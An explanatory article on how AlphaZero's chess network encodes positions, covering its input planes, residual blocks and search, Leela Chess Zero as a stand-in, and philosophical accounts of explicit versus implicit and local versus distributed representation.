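# How AlphaZero's neural network represents chess positions, and whether the representation is explicit or distributed

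## AlphaZero's network and the form in which a position enters it

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It learned each game by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without human games to copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that in chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. The fully trained program lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

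AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and thresholds whose numerical settings come from training. It takes in a position and outputs an estimate of the game's result and a probability for every move. The search applies the network to many possible continuations before AlphaZero chooses a move. Because the search is a general-purpose procedure supplied with the rules of the game, everything AlphaZero has learned about chess, including how to represent a position, is in the network.

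### The network, the search and the training

The network is a function (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position, p is a list of move probabilities, and v is a number between −1 (the side to move loses) and 1 (it wins). The network's weights, θ, are the millions of numbers that training adjusts and that afterwards stay the same for every position.

The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), builds a tree with the current position at its root and the possible moves as branches. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, written by the volunteers behind an open program modelled on AlphaZero, sets out the loop. Starting at the root, the search follows one move after another until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The search then carries the value v back up the path and updates the average result, Q, of every move along it, while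 the probabilities p become the prior weights, P, of the moves available in the new position. At each step down the tree the search takes the move with the highest score

Q + k · P · √N_total / (1 + N),

where N counts the visits to that move, N_total counts the visits to the position before it, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose k is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. A move with Q = 0.20, P = 0.5 and 60 visits scores about 0.28. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.3 and only 5 visits scores 0.60, so the search tries the less explored move next. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

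Each evaluation is a separate pass through the network, which carries nothing over from one pass to the next. The search tree, with its lines of play and visit counts, is stored outside the network, and much of the program's strength comes from it. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, list an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of 1620 for AlphaZero's network when it simply plays its most probable move, and 1853 when it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best.

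Training uses the search to improve the network. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and runs 800 simulations of the search for each move. For each position it keeps the search's final distribution over moves, π, and the eventual result of the game, z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training then changes the weights so as to lower the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third penalises large weights. Silver and colleagues trained the network for 700,000 steps, each on 4,096 positions drawn from 44 million self-play games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained it again from scratch for a million steps, saving a copy every thousand, for *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the main direct study of the network's interior.

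That formula scores only the two outputs, apart from a mild penalty on large weights. It doesn't specify how the numbers between input and output record a position. The network could represent king safety with a single number or spread it over hundreds, and training would not favour either arrangement as long as the outputs were the same.

### What the network receives

A position enters the network as a stack of planes, 8×8 grids with one number for each square of the board. Silver and colleagues use fourteen planes for each of eight positions (the current one and the seven before it) and seven more for facts about the game as a whole.

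| Content | Planes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the side to move, one plane per piece type | 6 for each of 8 positions | 1 where such a piece stands, otherwise 0 |
| Opponent's pieces, one plane per piece type | 6 for each of 8 positions | 1 where such a piece stands, otherwise 0 |
| Repetitions of the position | 2 for each of 8 positions | the same value on all 64 squares |
| Colour of the side to move | 1 | the same value on all 64 squares |
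| Total number of moves played | 1 | a count, the same on all 64 squares |
| Castling rights of the side to move | 2 | the same value on all 64 squares |
| Castling rights of the opponent | 2 | the same value on all 64 squares |
| Moves without progress (for the fifty-move rule) | 1 | a count, the same on all 64 squares |

That makes 14 × 8 + 7 = 119 planes and 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers, most of which are zero. The piece planes have 6,144 entries, and at most 256 of them can equal 1, because each of the eight positions has at most 32 pieces.

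The stack always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move. When Black is to move, as McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero flips the board both vertically and horizontally, a half-turn that puts Black's starting side at the near edge of the grid. White's king starts on e1, but the half-turn moves Black's king from e8 to d1, so the network has to handle both arrangements.

In a position with a white knight on c7, a black king on e8 and a black rook on a8, the knight attacks the king and the rook at once, which chess players call a fork. Black has to answer the check and will often lose the rook. Since the black king is in check, it must be Black's turn, so the board enters the network rotated 180 degrees. For the current position, the plane for the mover's king has a 1 at d1, the plane for the mover's rooks has a 1 at h1, and the plane for the opponent's knights has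 a 1 at f2. The remaining pieces add their own 1s, and the seven earlier positions fill their own sets of planes. None of the 7,616 entries specifically marks the fork or the check.

A short calculation could detect the fork by adding the three entries, subtracting 2, and replacing any negative result with 0. The result is 1 when all three pieces stand on those squares and 0 otherwise. But this detects only one fork on one set of squares, and a knight on a central square can attack a king and a rook in 56 different arrangements. Whether the fork wins anything also depends on other facts about the position, such as whether a black queen on d8 can take the knight.

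Other facts are easier to compute from the input. The material balance by the textbook values, for example, is a weighted sum of the entries, with weights of 1 for pawns, 3 for knights and bishops, 5 for rooks and 9 for queens, and the same weights with a minus sign for the opponent's pieces. Computing it requires no threshold and no comparison between entries.

AlphaZero's input contains the locations of the pieces and the other information needed to apply the rules. Older chess programs were also given features designed by people. According to *Chess AI* (2021), the inputs to NeuroChess, a program from 1995, included the number of weak pawns and the relative position of knight and queen. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played evaluated a position by a weighted sum of hand-written features, including mobility, king safety and having both bishops.

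The table above has no plane for en passant, the rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. The network has to work out when this right exists. The Chess Programming Wiki points out that the earlier positions supply this information implicitly. If a pawn is on e4 now and was on e2 one move ago, the right exists. McGrath and colleagues write that the current position alone would capture the full state of the game, but given their own list of planes, this is not quite true for en passant. They also say that adding the earlier positions improves play only marginally.

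### Twenty blocks of activations

The network transforms the 7,616 input numbers in twenty successive stages, called blocks or layers. Each block outputs 256 planes of 8×8, or 16,384 numbers.

A unit, or neuron, is the component that produces one of these numbers, and the number it produces for a given position is its activation. In AlphaZero, a unit is one channel at one square. A channel is a plane of 64 activations, which the network computes with the same filter at every square. For example, channel 17 in block 6 has one unit at e4 and another at e5, and both apply the same arithmetic, each to the area around its own square.

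Activations depend on the position, so moving a pawn from e2 to e4 may change them throughout the network, while every weight keeps the value it had at the end of training. One position produces 327,680 activations at the ends of the twenty blocks, and the convolutions that produce them contain about 22.7 million weights, going by the network's dimensions. A study of how AlphaZero represents positions is mainly a study of activations, which the network computes using its weights.

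The basic operation is the weighted sum, which multiplies each activation in a list by a weight and adds the products. With activations 2, 0 and 5 and weights 1, −1 and 0.5, the sum is 2 − 0 + 2.5 = 4.5. If each of the 16,384 activations in a block is a coordinate, each chess position is a point in a 16,384-dimensional space. A list of 16,384 weights defines a direction in that space, and the weighted sum measures how far along that direction a position lies, up to a scaling factor. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The weights that define a direction need not be part of AlphaZero. Researchers often fit them afterwards to read information from the activations, without changing the network.

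The network computes its weighted sums as 3×3 convolutions. To compute a channel at e4, a convolution multiplies each of the previous stage's channels at e4 and the eight surrounding squares by a weight and adds the products. With 256 channels, each new number requires 9 × 256 = 2,304 products. The weights are the same for every square. After some rescaling, a threshold called a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with 0. The fork calculation above was a small example of a weighted sum followed by this threshold.

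Sources count the stages differently. *Chess AI* and the Chess Programming Wiki speak of 19 residual blocks, the wiki adding a plain convolutional layer in front of them, while McGrath and colleagues speak of 20 layers. The counts agree if the first of the twenty is the plain layer, and the formula that McGrath and colleagues give for a residual block does start at the second:

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹)).

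Here zˡ is the full set of activations after block l, and gˡ stands for two further convolutions. The block copies its input forward and adds something to it. The copying is the skip connection. If a unit had activation 3.0 after block 7 and the convolutions of block 8 produce −1.2 at the same place, the unit's activation after block 8 is 1.8. Had they produced −4, it would be 0. (There is a ceiling as well, since AlphaZero clips activations at 15.)

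Because of the skip connection, information that one block computes can persist through later blocks unless something overwrites it. Corresponding units in successive blocks also tend to respond to similar positions. For example, channel 17 at e4 after block 8 starts from the value that channel 17 at e4 had after block 7.

The activations also line up with the board, because no stage shrinks the 8×8 grid. Each activation belongs to a square, so a researcher can overlay any channel on the board and see where its values are high. However, an activation need not describe its own square. Once layers have passed information between squares, a unit at a1 may encode information about the king on g8 or the game as a whole.

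### Why a long diagonal takes several steps

Each 3×3 convolution combines a square's values with those of its immediate neighbours, so information spreads by at most one king step per convolution. The first block has one convolution and each later block has two, so after block l an activation can depend on squares up to 2l − 1 king steps away. That is one step after the first block, three after the second, five after the third and seven after the fourth.

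A bishop on a1 controls h8 if the six squares between them are empty. The corners are seven king steps apart, so no activation at h8 can depend on the bishop before the end of the fourth block. The network could compute this control by passing a signal along the diagonal. A unit at b2 registers a bishop to its lower left, a unit at c3 registers that b2 has the signal and is empty, and so on up to h8. A unit nearer the middle can combine information from both ends sooner. For example, three blocks are enough for a unit at e5, which is four steps from a1 and three from h8. The architecture permits both schemes, but training may not have produced either.

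The network can detect short-range patterns earlier. In the turned-round fork, the knight stands on f2, with the king two files to one side and the rook two files to the other. The first convolution can mark e1 as next to a king and g1 as next to a rook, and the second can combine those marks with the knight on f2. The result is available at the end of the second block.

Silver and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of network suits chess less well than Go. Go's rules depend on adjacent points and are the same across the board, whereas in chess a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank. A filter applies identical weights at every square, so it has no built-in way to distinguish the second rank from the third. The network has to infer this from the edge of the board, where part of the 3×3 window has no squares to cover, and the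 information must then spread inwards. Monroe and Chalmers call convolutions poorly equipped for long-range interactions. The effect on AlphaZero is limited, since any square can affect any other after four of the twenty blocks, but a concept involving distant pieces can hardly appear in the first layer or two.

### From the last block to a move

After the twentieth block the network splits into two short branches, called heads. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the same study, describes both. The value head combines the channels at each square, takes a weighted sum across the whole board and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

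The policy head produces 73 planes of 8×8, or 4,672 numbers. Each plane represents one type of move, and each position in the plane represents the square the piece starts from. Fifty-six planes cover straight and diagonal moves, in eight compass directions and over distances of one to seven squares. Eight planes cover knight moves, and nine cover the promotion of a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. Promotion to a queen is the default. White's move e2–e4 is the number at e2 in the plane for "two squares north". AlphaZero sets the numbers for illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. When Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

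The policy head uses 1×1 convolutions, which combine the channels at each square without using neighbouring squares. The raw score of every move by the piece on e2 therefore depends only on the 256 activations at e2 after the last block. Any information relevant to a move, such as a pin, a threat on the far side of the board or the safety of the destination, must already be encoded in those activations. The value head sums over all 64 squares, so it can use information from anywhere on the board.

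### Leela Chess Zero as a stand-in

AlphaZero's weights are not public. McGrath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that sharing the code, weights or activations would be technically infeasible. They released only trees of move preferences and a processed form of the activations online. An outside researcher therefore cannot feed AlphaZero a new position, or change one activation and see whether the chosen move changes.

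Much of the later research uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero that volunteers began in 2018. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) presents it as an attempt to make up for the public's lack of access to AlphaZero. Anyone can download Leela's many networks, which differ considerably from one another.

The early Leela Chess Zero networks closely resemble AlphaZero's. *Neural network topology* describes a stack of residual blocks with 3×3 convolutions and gives 20 blocks of 256 channels as one typical size. The input has 112 planes instead of 119, which *UniMaia* (2026) lists. Each of eight positions has thirteen planes, including one repetition plane where AlphaZero has two. The other eight planes include one filled with ones, which helps to mark the edge of the board. A larger difference is that each block also averages every channel over the whole board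 and uses the averages to rescale and shift the channels. The four-block delay calculated for AlphaZero therefore does not apply, because a piece on a1 can affect the activations at h8 within one block, though only through its share in a board-wide average.

In 2022 the Leela project moved to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, roughly words, and Leela takes in a position as 64 tokens, one per square. Each token is a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each square collect information from all the others, in proportions that depend on the position, so a1 and h8 can exchange information in one step. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela network with 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and 109 million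 weights. Its attention includes an extra term that the network computes from the whole board, which makes it easier for the links between squares to depend on the whole position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer design with a term of the same kind, and reports that building the design into Leela added more than 100 Elo points.

Several of these differences affect how far a result about Leela applies to AlphaZero. The transformer's input contains chess geometry that AlphaZero's lacks. Each square comes with 64 binary values marking the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move, and according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network applies a learned transformation to all this before the first layer. If a probe finds knight moves or open diagonals in Leela's earliest layers, the input already supplied part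 of that information.

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied was also trained differently from AlphaZero's. It learned to imitate the search results of an earlier Leela network instead of learning from its own games, though the researchers regard the two objectives as similar. They also trained it further to ignore earlier positions, which AlphaZero always takes as input, because the original network's output sometimes changed a lot with the history, for reasons they could not identify.

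Leela's transformer scores a move from the activations at both the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, while AlphaZero's policy head uses only the square it leaves. If Leela is found to keep information about a move on its destination square, that may therefore be a result of its output format. The two also differ in strength without search. Monroe and Chalmers rate their largest transformer, which they trained on self-play games from the Leela project, at 2347 when it plays its most probable move, compared with 1620 for AlphaZero. Their transformer may well compute things in a single pass that AlphaZero relies on tree search for.

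In every block, AlphaZero cuts off each activation separately at zero, so a single unit can be inactive for most positions and active for a few. This gives some reason to expect that a unit represents one thing. There is less reason to expect this of the numbers that Leela's transformer passes from layer to layer, because they go through no such cut-off.

On balance, evidence from Leela is a fair guide to what training on self-play games can produce, and so to which chess concepts a network of this kind is likely to contain. It is a weaker guide to where a concept is located in AlphaZero's network, by which block it appears, and how many units help represent it. The early convolutional Leela networks are safer stand-ins on all three points than the transformers, although researchers have recently studied the transformers more.

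Two questions arise about the 16,384 activations that a block of AlphaZero's network produces for a position like the one with the knight on c7. The first is whether the fork is explicit, meaning that it has its own state or pattern that takes little further work to read, or implicit, meaning that it follows from the information in the activations but the network has yet to compute it. The second is whether the code is local, with one unit standing for one concept, or distributed, with many units taking part in each concept and each unit taking part in several.

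## What it means for information to be explicit

A chess program can follow a policy that appears nowhere in its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program, at any level, amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early."

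### Information without a representation of its own

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) used Dennett's example to ask how a system can contain information that it does not represent. For Cummins, information is explicit only if the running system contains a token of it, a concrete instance such as an entry in memory. The program's text doesn't settle whether information is explicit. For example, a program might contain only the general rule "develop the highest-rated piece" and, in the opening, use it to create and store the goal "develop the queen". That goal would be explicit even though no programmer had written it.

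Cummins set this possibility aside as too easy. He supposed that the program never creates such a goal and described three other places where the information could be.

Information can be implicit in a program's flow of control, the order in which it does things. Suppose a program that tests circuits checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. It doesn't need to store the fact that the power supply works, because it reaches the capacitors only when that is true. A chess program might similarly consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon.

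Information can also depend on the environment. A driver can reach a house by following directions such as "two lefts, then a right", but the directions don't contain the address, and nobody could work it out from them without the streets or a map. In a chess example, a program uses weak tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the program's knights, so the queen comes out early in game after game, though Cummins remarks that bringing it out is really the opponent's goal.

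Finally, a program may carry out a rule without representing it. It might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, develop the queen" but have no record of the rule that it could reason from or revise. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches under tension without representing any rule about stretching. The same program does represent the position on the board, because another instruction makes it store the new position after every move.

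AlphaZero's activations are the natural candidates for explicit information in Cummins's sense, since the network computes new ones for each position. The weights are more like instructions that the network carries out. If training had given the network a tendency to move its queen early, that tendency could lie entirely in the weights, with no activation representing it. The flow of control can hold very little information, because the network performs the same operations in the same order for every position.

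Information that AlphaZero relies on can be in the rules of the game, outside its neural network. For example, a bishop that shields its king from attack may not make a move that exposes the king. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, so it would obey this restriction even if its network had never learned it.

Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains Dennett's own division of representations into explicit, implicit and tacit. An explicit representation is physically stored in a system that can interpret and use it. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is built into the system's workings. If a pocket calculator found 2 + 2 in a stored table of sums, the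 table's entries would be explicit. Ordinary calculators have no such table. They represent addition tacitly, because engineers designed their circuits to add correctly and the calculators don't read those circuits as instructions.

Cummins says that a system does not represent the rules it merely executes. Spitzer argues that tacit representations are representations, because circuits that add carry information about how to add and have the function of carrying it. Whether or not this counts as representation, the information is not explicit, and neither is any information AlphaZero's weights hold about how to play.

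Dennett's category of implicit representation is very wide. The rules of chess and the starting position together determine whether White can force a win, so a system that stored both would implicitly represent the answer, although working it out is far beyond any computer. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh avoids this consequence by arguing that a system need not represent a piece of knowledge, even implicitly, if recovering it would take too much computation.

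### Structure and speed of access

Kirsh's *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) argues that the ordinary distinction between explicit and implicit is confused and even inconsistent. According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh traced the usual idea of explicitness to four properties of written words: a word has a definite place on the page, has a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when it moves to another sentence, and is available at once to anyone who knows the language.

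Only the last of these properties concerns access, and information can have the others without it. For example, a sentence giving a bishop's square might appear in a thousand-page book without an index. The information is explicit by the standard of structure, since the sentence has a definite place and a clear meaning, but not by the standard of access, since a reader could need days to find it.

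Kirsh gave priority to access. By his criterion, a system can read explicit information in constant time, which means that the number of steps stays below a fixed limit however large the problem becomes. Looking up a numbered entry in a computer's memory takes about the same time whether the table has ten entries or a million, but searching an unsorted list takes longer as the list grows. Kirsh's own example of implicit information is the number 5 in the expression "the cube root of 125", because someone has to calculate it.

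Robert Hadley replied in 1995 that Kirsh had not shown the ordinary usage to be seriously confused. He also found the new criterion too strict. Because longer sentences take longer to understand, it would exclude almost every sentence of natural language, even though most people consider a plain written sentence a standard example of explicit information. Hadley offered definitions that keep most of the common intuitions. He argued that under these definitions, the 1980s dispute over whether the mind stores its rules as explicit symbols or implicitly in networks of connections is still meaningful.

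The constant-time criterion is too lenient for AlphaZero. The board always has 64 squares, and a pass through the network always takes the same number of operations, so everything the network computes in a pass, including its final estimate of the game's result, is available from the input in constant time. Since chess has a finite number of positions, the result with perfect play is also available in constant time in principle. The criterion must therefore require the number of steps to be small as well as fixed.

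Kirsh's later work treats explicitness as a matter of degree. In a 2003 encyclopedia article, he related it to how much computation it takes to recover or use the information. The philosopher Andy Clark, whose view Steiner also describes, added a second scale for the variety of ways in which a system can use the information. Monge Martínez (1998), in *Explicitness with psychological ground*, also treated explicitness as continuous, but kept a requirement about structure.

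Steiner argues for keeping that requirement because, if ease of access were enough, knowledge stored in a network's connections would count as explicit even while the network was not using it. That would erase the difference between information a system could use and information that is present now. He defines a system as representing something explicitly at a given moment if it then contains a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure may consist of many units that also belong to other structures, as long as the whole set does not carry another content at the same time. He counts information stored in the connection weights as implicit.

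For AlphaZero, it is most useful to combine the two requirements and call information explicit when it is a pattern among the numbers for the current position and takes little further computation to read. The first requirement excludes information held only in the weights. The second distinguishes a fork the network has already worked out from one it could still derive from the locations of the pieces.

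### Why the amount of information cannot draw the line

The amount of information a block contains about a fork does not show whether that information is explicit. The standard measure of this amount, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is mutual information, written I(c; z), which is how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about c. If half the positions in a collection contain a fork, finding out whether a given position has one provides one bit of information. The input z⁰ already provides the whole bit, because the locations of the pieces determine whether there is a fork.

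No later block can provide more. Let c be the presence of a fork and z¹ the activations after the first block. The information that z⁰ and z¹ together give about c can be added up in either order:

I(c; z⁰) + I(c; z¹ | z⁰) = I(c; z¹) + I(c; z⁰ | z¹).

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". The second term on the left is zero, because the network computes z¹ from z⁰ alone, so z¹ tells nothing new to someone who has the input. The last term cannot be negative. It follows that

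I(c; z⁰) ≥ I(c; z¹),

and the same argument applies to every later block. This is the data processing inequality. McGrath and colleagues point out that a network can lose information, for instance by turning every input into zeros, but can never create any. By Shannon's measure, then, no block represents any chess concept better than the raw input does.

The measure also ignores the form that information takes. As McGrath and colleagues note, an image contains the same information after someone reversibly scrambles its pixels or encrypts it. But how easy the information is to use depends on both its form and who or what is reading it. A chess diagram with its squares shuffled by a fixed scheme would be nearly useless to a player. The shuffling would make no difference to a weighted sum fitted to many shuffled diagrams, since each weight would go to the new location of its square. A strong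 cipher that mixed all the entries together would make the information unusable to both the player and the weighted sum, but not to a program with the key.

McGrath and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of layers as making information available to a reader with limited computing power. To measure this, one can choose a set of permitted readers and find how well the best of them predicts the concept:

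usable information = E₀ − E(z).

Here E₀ is the average squared error of the best constant guess, and E(z) is the average squared error of the best permitted reader that takes z as input. Unlike Shannon information, this quantity can rise from one layer to the next.

For example, in an ending where each player has one bishop, players want to know whether the bishops stand on squares of different colours, because such endings are often drawn. Let a be 1 if White's bishop is on a light square and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for Black's bishop. The concept c is 1 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the four combinations of a and b are equally common and that the permitted readers are weighted sums of a and b, plus a constant. Given only a or only b, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best weighted sum is the constant guess of 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25,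 so the usable information is zero.

A network can compute one more number, h, by adding a and b, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with 0. Then h is 1 only when both bishops are on light squares, and c equals a + b − 2h, so a weighted sum of a, b and h gives c without error. The usable information about c rises from 0 to 0.25, while the Shannon information stays at one bit.

### Four cases

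The square of a piece in AlphaZero's input is explicit on every definition. The king's plane has a single 1, and reading that entry takes one step, though finding it without knowing where to look could take up to 64 steps. A single weighted sum of the plane's entries also gives the number of the king's file, if each entry's weight is the number of its file.

A fork in the same input has no entry of its own, so Cummins would not call it explicit. Dennett's term "implicit" describes it better, but not perfectly. The pieces' locations imply a fork only when combined with a rule about how knights move, and the piece planes don't contain that rule.

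It is less certain whether the fork is explicit under the access criterion. A knight can attack a king and a rook at once in 1,672 arrangements, counting every square the knight could occupy. A program could check them all in constant time, so the fork is explicit if the criterion is taken literally, but it is implicit under a tighter limit on the number of steps. The search is at least local, because a knight and the squares it attacks always fit inside a 5×5 area. Larkin and Simon describe this locality as an advantage of diagrams, which organise information by location and often put much of what an inference needs in one place.

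A weighted sum of the input cannot identify every fork. Suppose a white knight stands on either c7 or f7, and Black has either a king on e8 and a rook on a8 or a king on d8 and a rook on h8. The knight on c7 forks only the first pair, and the knight on f7 forks only the second. Each piece on each square adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum. If the rest of the input stays the same, the totals for the two positions with forks therefore have the same sum as the totals for the two without, so no cut-off can put both forks above it and both other positions below it. A weighted sum may still do better than chance on real games, because white knights on c7 often fork something.

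The way a bishop moves is a different sort of information because it is the same in every position. If AlphaZero's network has learned it, the weights hold it. Cummins would call it a rule that the network executes without representing it, and Dennett would call it tacit. It could count as explicit under Clark's emphasis on ease of use, since the network applies it whenever a bishop is on the board, but Steiner would not call it explicit.

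No test on activations can directly find the rule that bishops move diagonally, because a probe must be trained to predict something that varies between positions, and the rule is the same in every position. Researchers can instead test for consequences of the rule that do vary, such as whether a bishop on a1 controls h8.

Stockfish 8, which McGrath and colleagues used for many of their concepts, evaluates a position with separate hand-written functions for material, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space, mobility and other features. The mobility function, for example, scores how freely each side's pieces can move, with separate values for the middlegame and the endgame. It then subtracts Black's score from White's. If White scores 0.9 and Black 0.4, mobility contributes 0.5 in White's favour.

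Once the function has run, that 0.5 is explicit under every definition. Before it runs, the position only implies the value. The name "mobility" in the source code helps programmers, but the running program would produce the same number under any other name. The program also executes the formula that turns possible moves into points without representing that formula. Similarly, an engine with an explicit mobility score might bring its queen out early, because a queen has more moves in the open, without representing that policy.

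| Information | Has a token during the run | Dennett's division | Quick to access | Readable by a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A king's square in AlphaZero's input | yes | explicit | yes | yes |
| A fork in AlphaZero's input | no | implicit | depends on the limit | not without error |
| How a bishop moves, in AlphaZero's weights | no | tacit | yes, if ease of use is enough | the test does not apply |
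| Mobility in Stockfish 8, after the function has run | yes | explicit | yes | yes |

The definitions give the same result for the king's square and the finished mobility score. Their results for the fork and the bishop differ because the definitions set different limits on computation and treat stored abilities differently.

### What a weighted sum can and cannot read

Most studies of AlphaZero's activations use the test in the last column. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a block's activations to predict a concept, then measure its accuracy on new positions. If the accuracy is high, a very simple decoder can extract the information. Accuracy varies by degree, which fits the graded view of explicitness, and it can increase from one block to the next even though Shannon information cannot.

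One reason to use weighted sums is that AlphaZero's own layers also begin with them. However, a weighted sum fitted by a researcher can use every activation in a block, whereas a single convolution combines only those at a square and its neighbours. A concept can therefore be easy for a researcher to read even when the activations that encode it are too far apart on the board for the next convolution to combine.

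The test can also miss information that the network can use. If a block held the colours of the two bishops' squares as separate activations, a weighted sum could not determine whether they differed, but the network could compute the answer with one more threshold. Failure shows only that the information is not available as a weighted sum of the activations.

A weighted sum that predicts a concept well from the network's activations still needs to be compared with a baseline. Even an untrained network turns the input into more than twice as many new numbers, and some of these may happen to make the concept easier to predict. McGrath and colleagues compared their results with weighted sums fitted directly to the input, which shows what the network's computation adds, and tracked the same measurements during training. Neither comparison establishes that AlphaZero uses the information. Steiner's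 definition requires a structure whose function is to carry the content, and a fitted weighted sum may pick up a pattern that doesn't affect which move AlphaZero chooses.

A good prediction also doesn't show how the information is arranged, because a weighted sum can predict equally well from one unit with a large weight or from thousands of units with small weights.

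## What it means for a representation to be distributed

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. If AlphaZero represented forks locally, one unit would be active exactly when the position contained a fork. In a distributed representation, a fork would be a pattern of activity over perhaps hundreds of units, which would also help to represent other features such as pins and passed pawns.

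This definition combines two properties, spread over many units and sharing of units between concepts. A code can have either one without the other.

### Spread, sharing and redundancy

A program could record the file of White's king in three on/off units, as a binary number from 000 for the a-file to 111 for the h-file. The king's file is then spread over three units that record nothing else. Two concepts could also share a unit without either being spread over several. If a single unit has an activation of 1 for a fork and also for a pin, that activation doesn't show which of them is present.

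The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a representation is distributed essentially because different contents share the same resources. His thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), defines distribution as "multiple contents represented over the same space", so that a single state of the system represents many things at once. Being spread over many units seemed too weak a test. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that a mental image also extends over many neurons, yet it would be odd to call it distributed in the intended sense. Sharing comes in degrees, because two concepts may have all their units in common or only a few. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder allowed that definitions based on matching items to resources may be misguided, and that distribution may essentially be some other property.

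Redundancy means that a code holds the same information more than once. The binary code for the king's file has no redundancy. Without the middle unit, the codes for the a-file (000) and the c-file (010) would be the same. In AlphaZero's input, the plane for the colour of the side to move holds 64 copies of one value, and any one of them would be enough to identify the side. The copies are useful because a convolution covers only a 3×3 area, so each part of the board needs its own copy. The plane is spread out and redundant, but its entries represent no other concept, so it isn't distributed in van Gelder's sense.

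### How the answer depends on the content

Each entry in AlphaZero's piece planes stands for one kind of piece on one square. A single entry represents a white knight on c7, whichever side is to move, so the code for it is local.

The same entries form a distributed code for the position as a whole. Each position is a pattern over all 7,616 entries, and the knight's entry is part of the pattern for every position with a knight on that square. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, each neuron must represent something, so it is local for that thing. In the slides, a distributed representation is a many-to-many relationship between two kinds of item, such as concepts and neurons, and the term, like "moving", makes sense only relative to something else.

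Whether a representation is local or distributed also depends on the scale at which it is examined. Hinton and colleagues described their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", because different modules deal with different kinds of thing while patterns overlap within each module. AlphaZero might, for example, use one channel to mark the squares that the player to move attacks. A fact such as "e4 is under attack" would then be represented locally, by a single unit, while the total number of attacked squares would be distributed over all 64 units.

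Even a local code soon produces widespread activity. The knight's single entry can affect nine squares in each of the first block's 256 channels, or 2,304 units. Hinton and colleagues found it hard to clearly distinguish a distributed code from a local one whose activity spreads to related units. The main difference they saw was that in the local code, one particular unit serves as a handle for the concept.

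Whether a code is local or distributed is a separate question from whether the information is explicit. Information is explicit when it has its own pattern and takes little computation to read.

| | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | A knight on c7, in AlphaZero's input. One entry stands for it. | The arrangement of all the pieces, in AlphaZero's input. It is a pattern of entries, each of which also occurs in other positions. |
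| **Implicit** | Whether the number of moves played is odd. This follows from one value, the move counter, but no weighted sum of that value gives the answer. | A fork, in AlphaZero's input. It follows from the entries for three pieces, which also bear on many other concepts. |

Implicit information has no pattern of its own, so the column headings in the lower row describe the information it follows from. If "local" meant that one unit stood for the implicit fact itself, the lower left cell would be empty, because such a unit would make the fact explicit.

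### Combining concepts

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that "distributed" covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. He explains them with coloured shapes, an example he takes from Thorpe, but the twelve kinds of piece that can occupy a chess square (six types in two colours) work equally well.

- A local code uses twelve units, one for each kind. AlphaZero's input works this way, with "mover" and "opponent" in place of the colours.
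- A compositional code uses eight units, six for the types and two for the colours. A white knight activates the knight unit and the white unit.
- A dense code uses four on/off units. They have 16 possible patterns, enough for the twelve kinds and an empty square.

A weighted sum can detect "white piece" in the local code by adding six entries, although no unit stands for colour. Olah similarly warns that a probe can predict "red" in his example from a code that arguably has no such feature. In a dense code with arbitrary assignments, a weighted sum fails for most such groupings.

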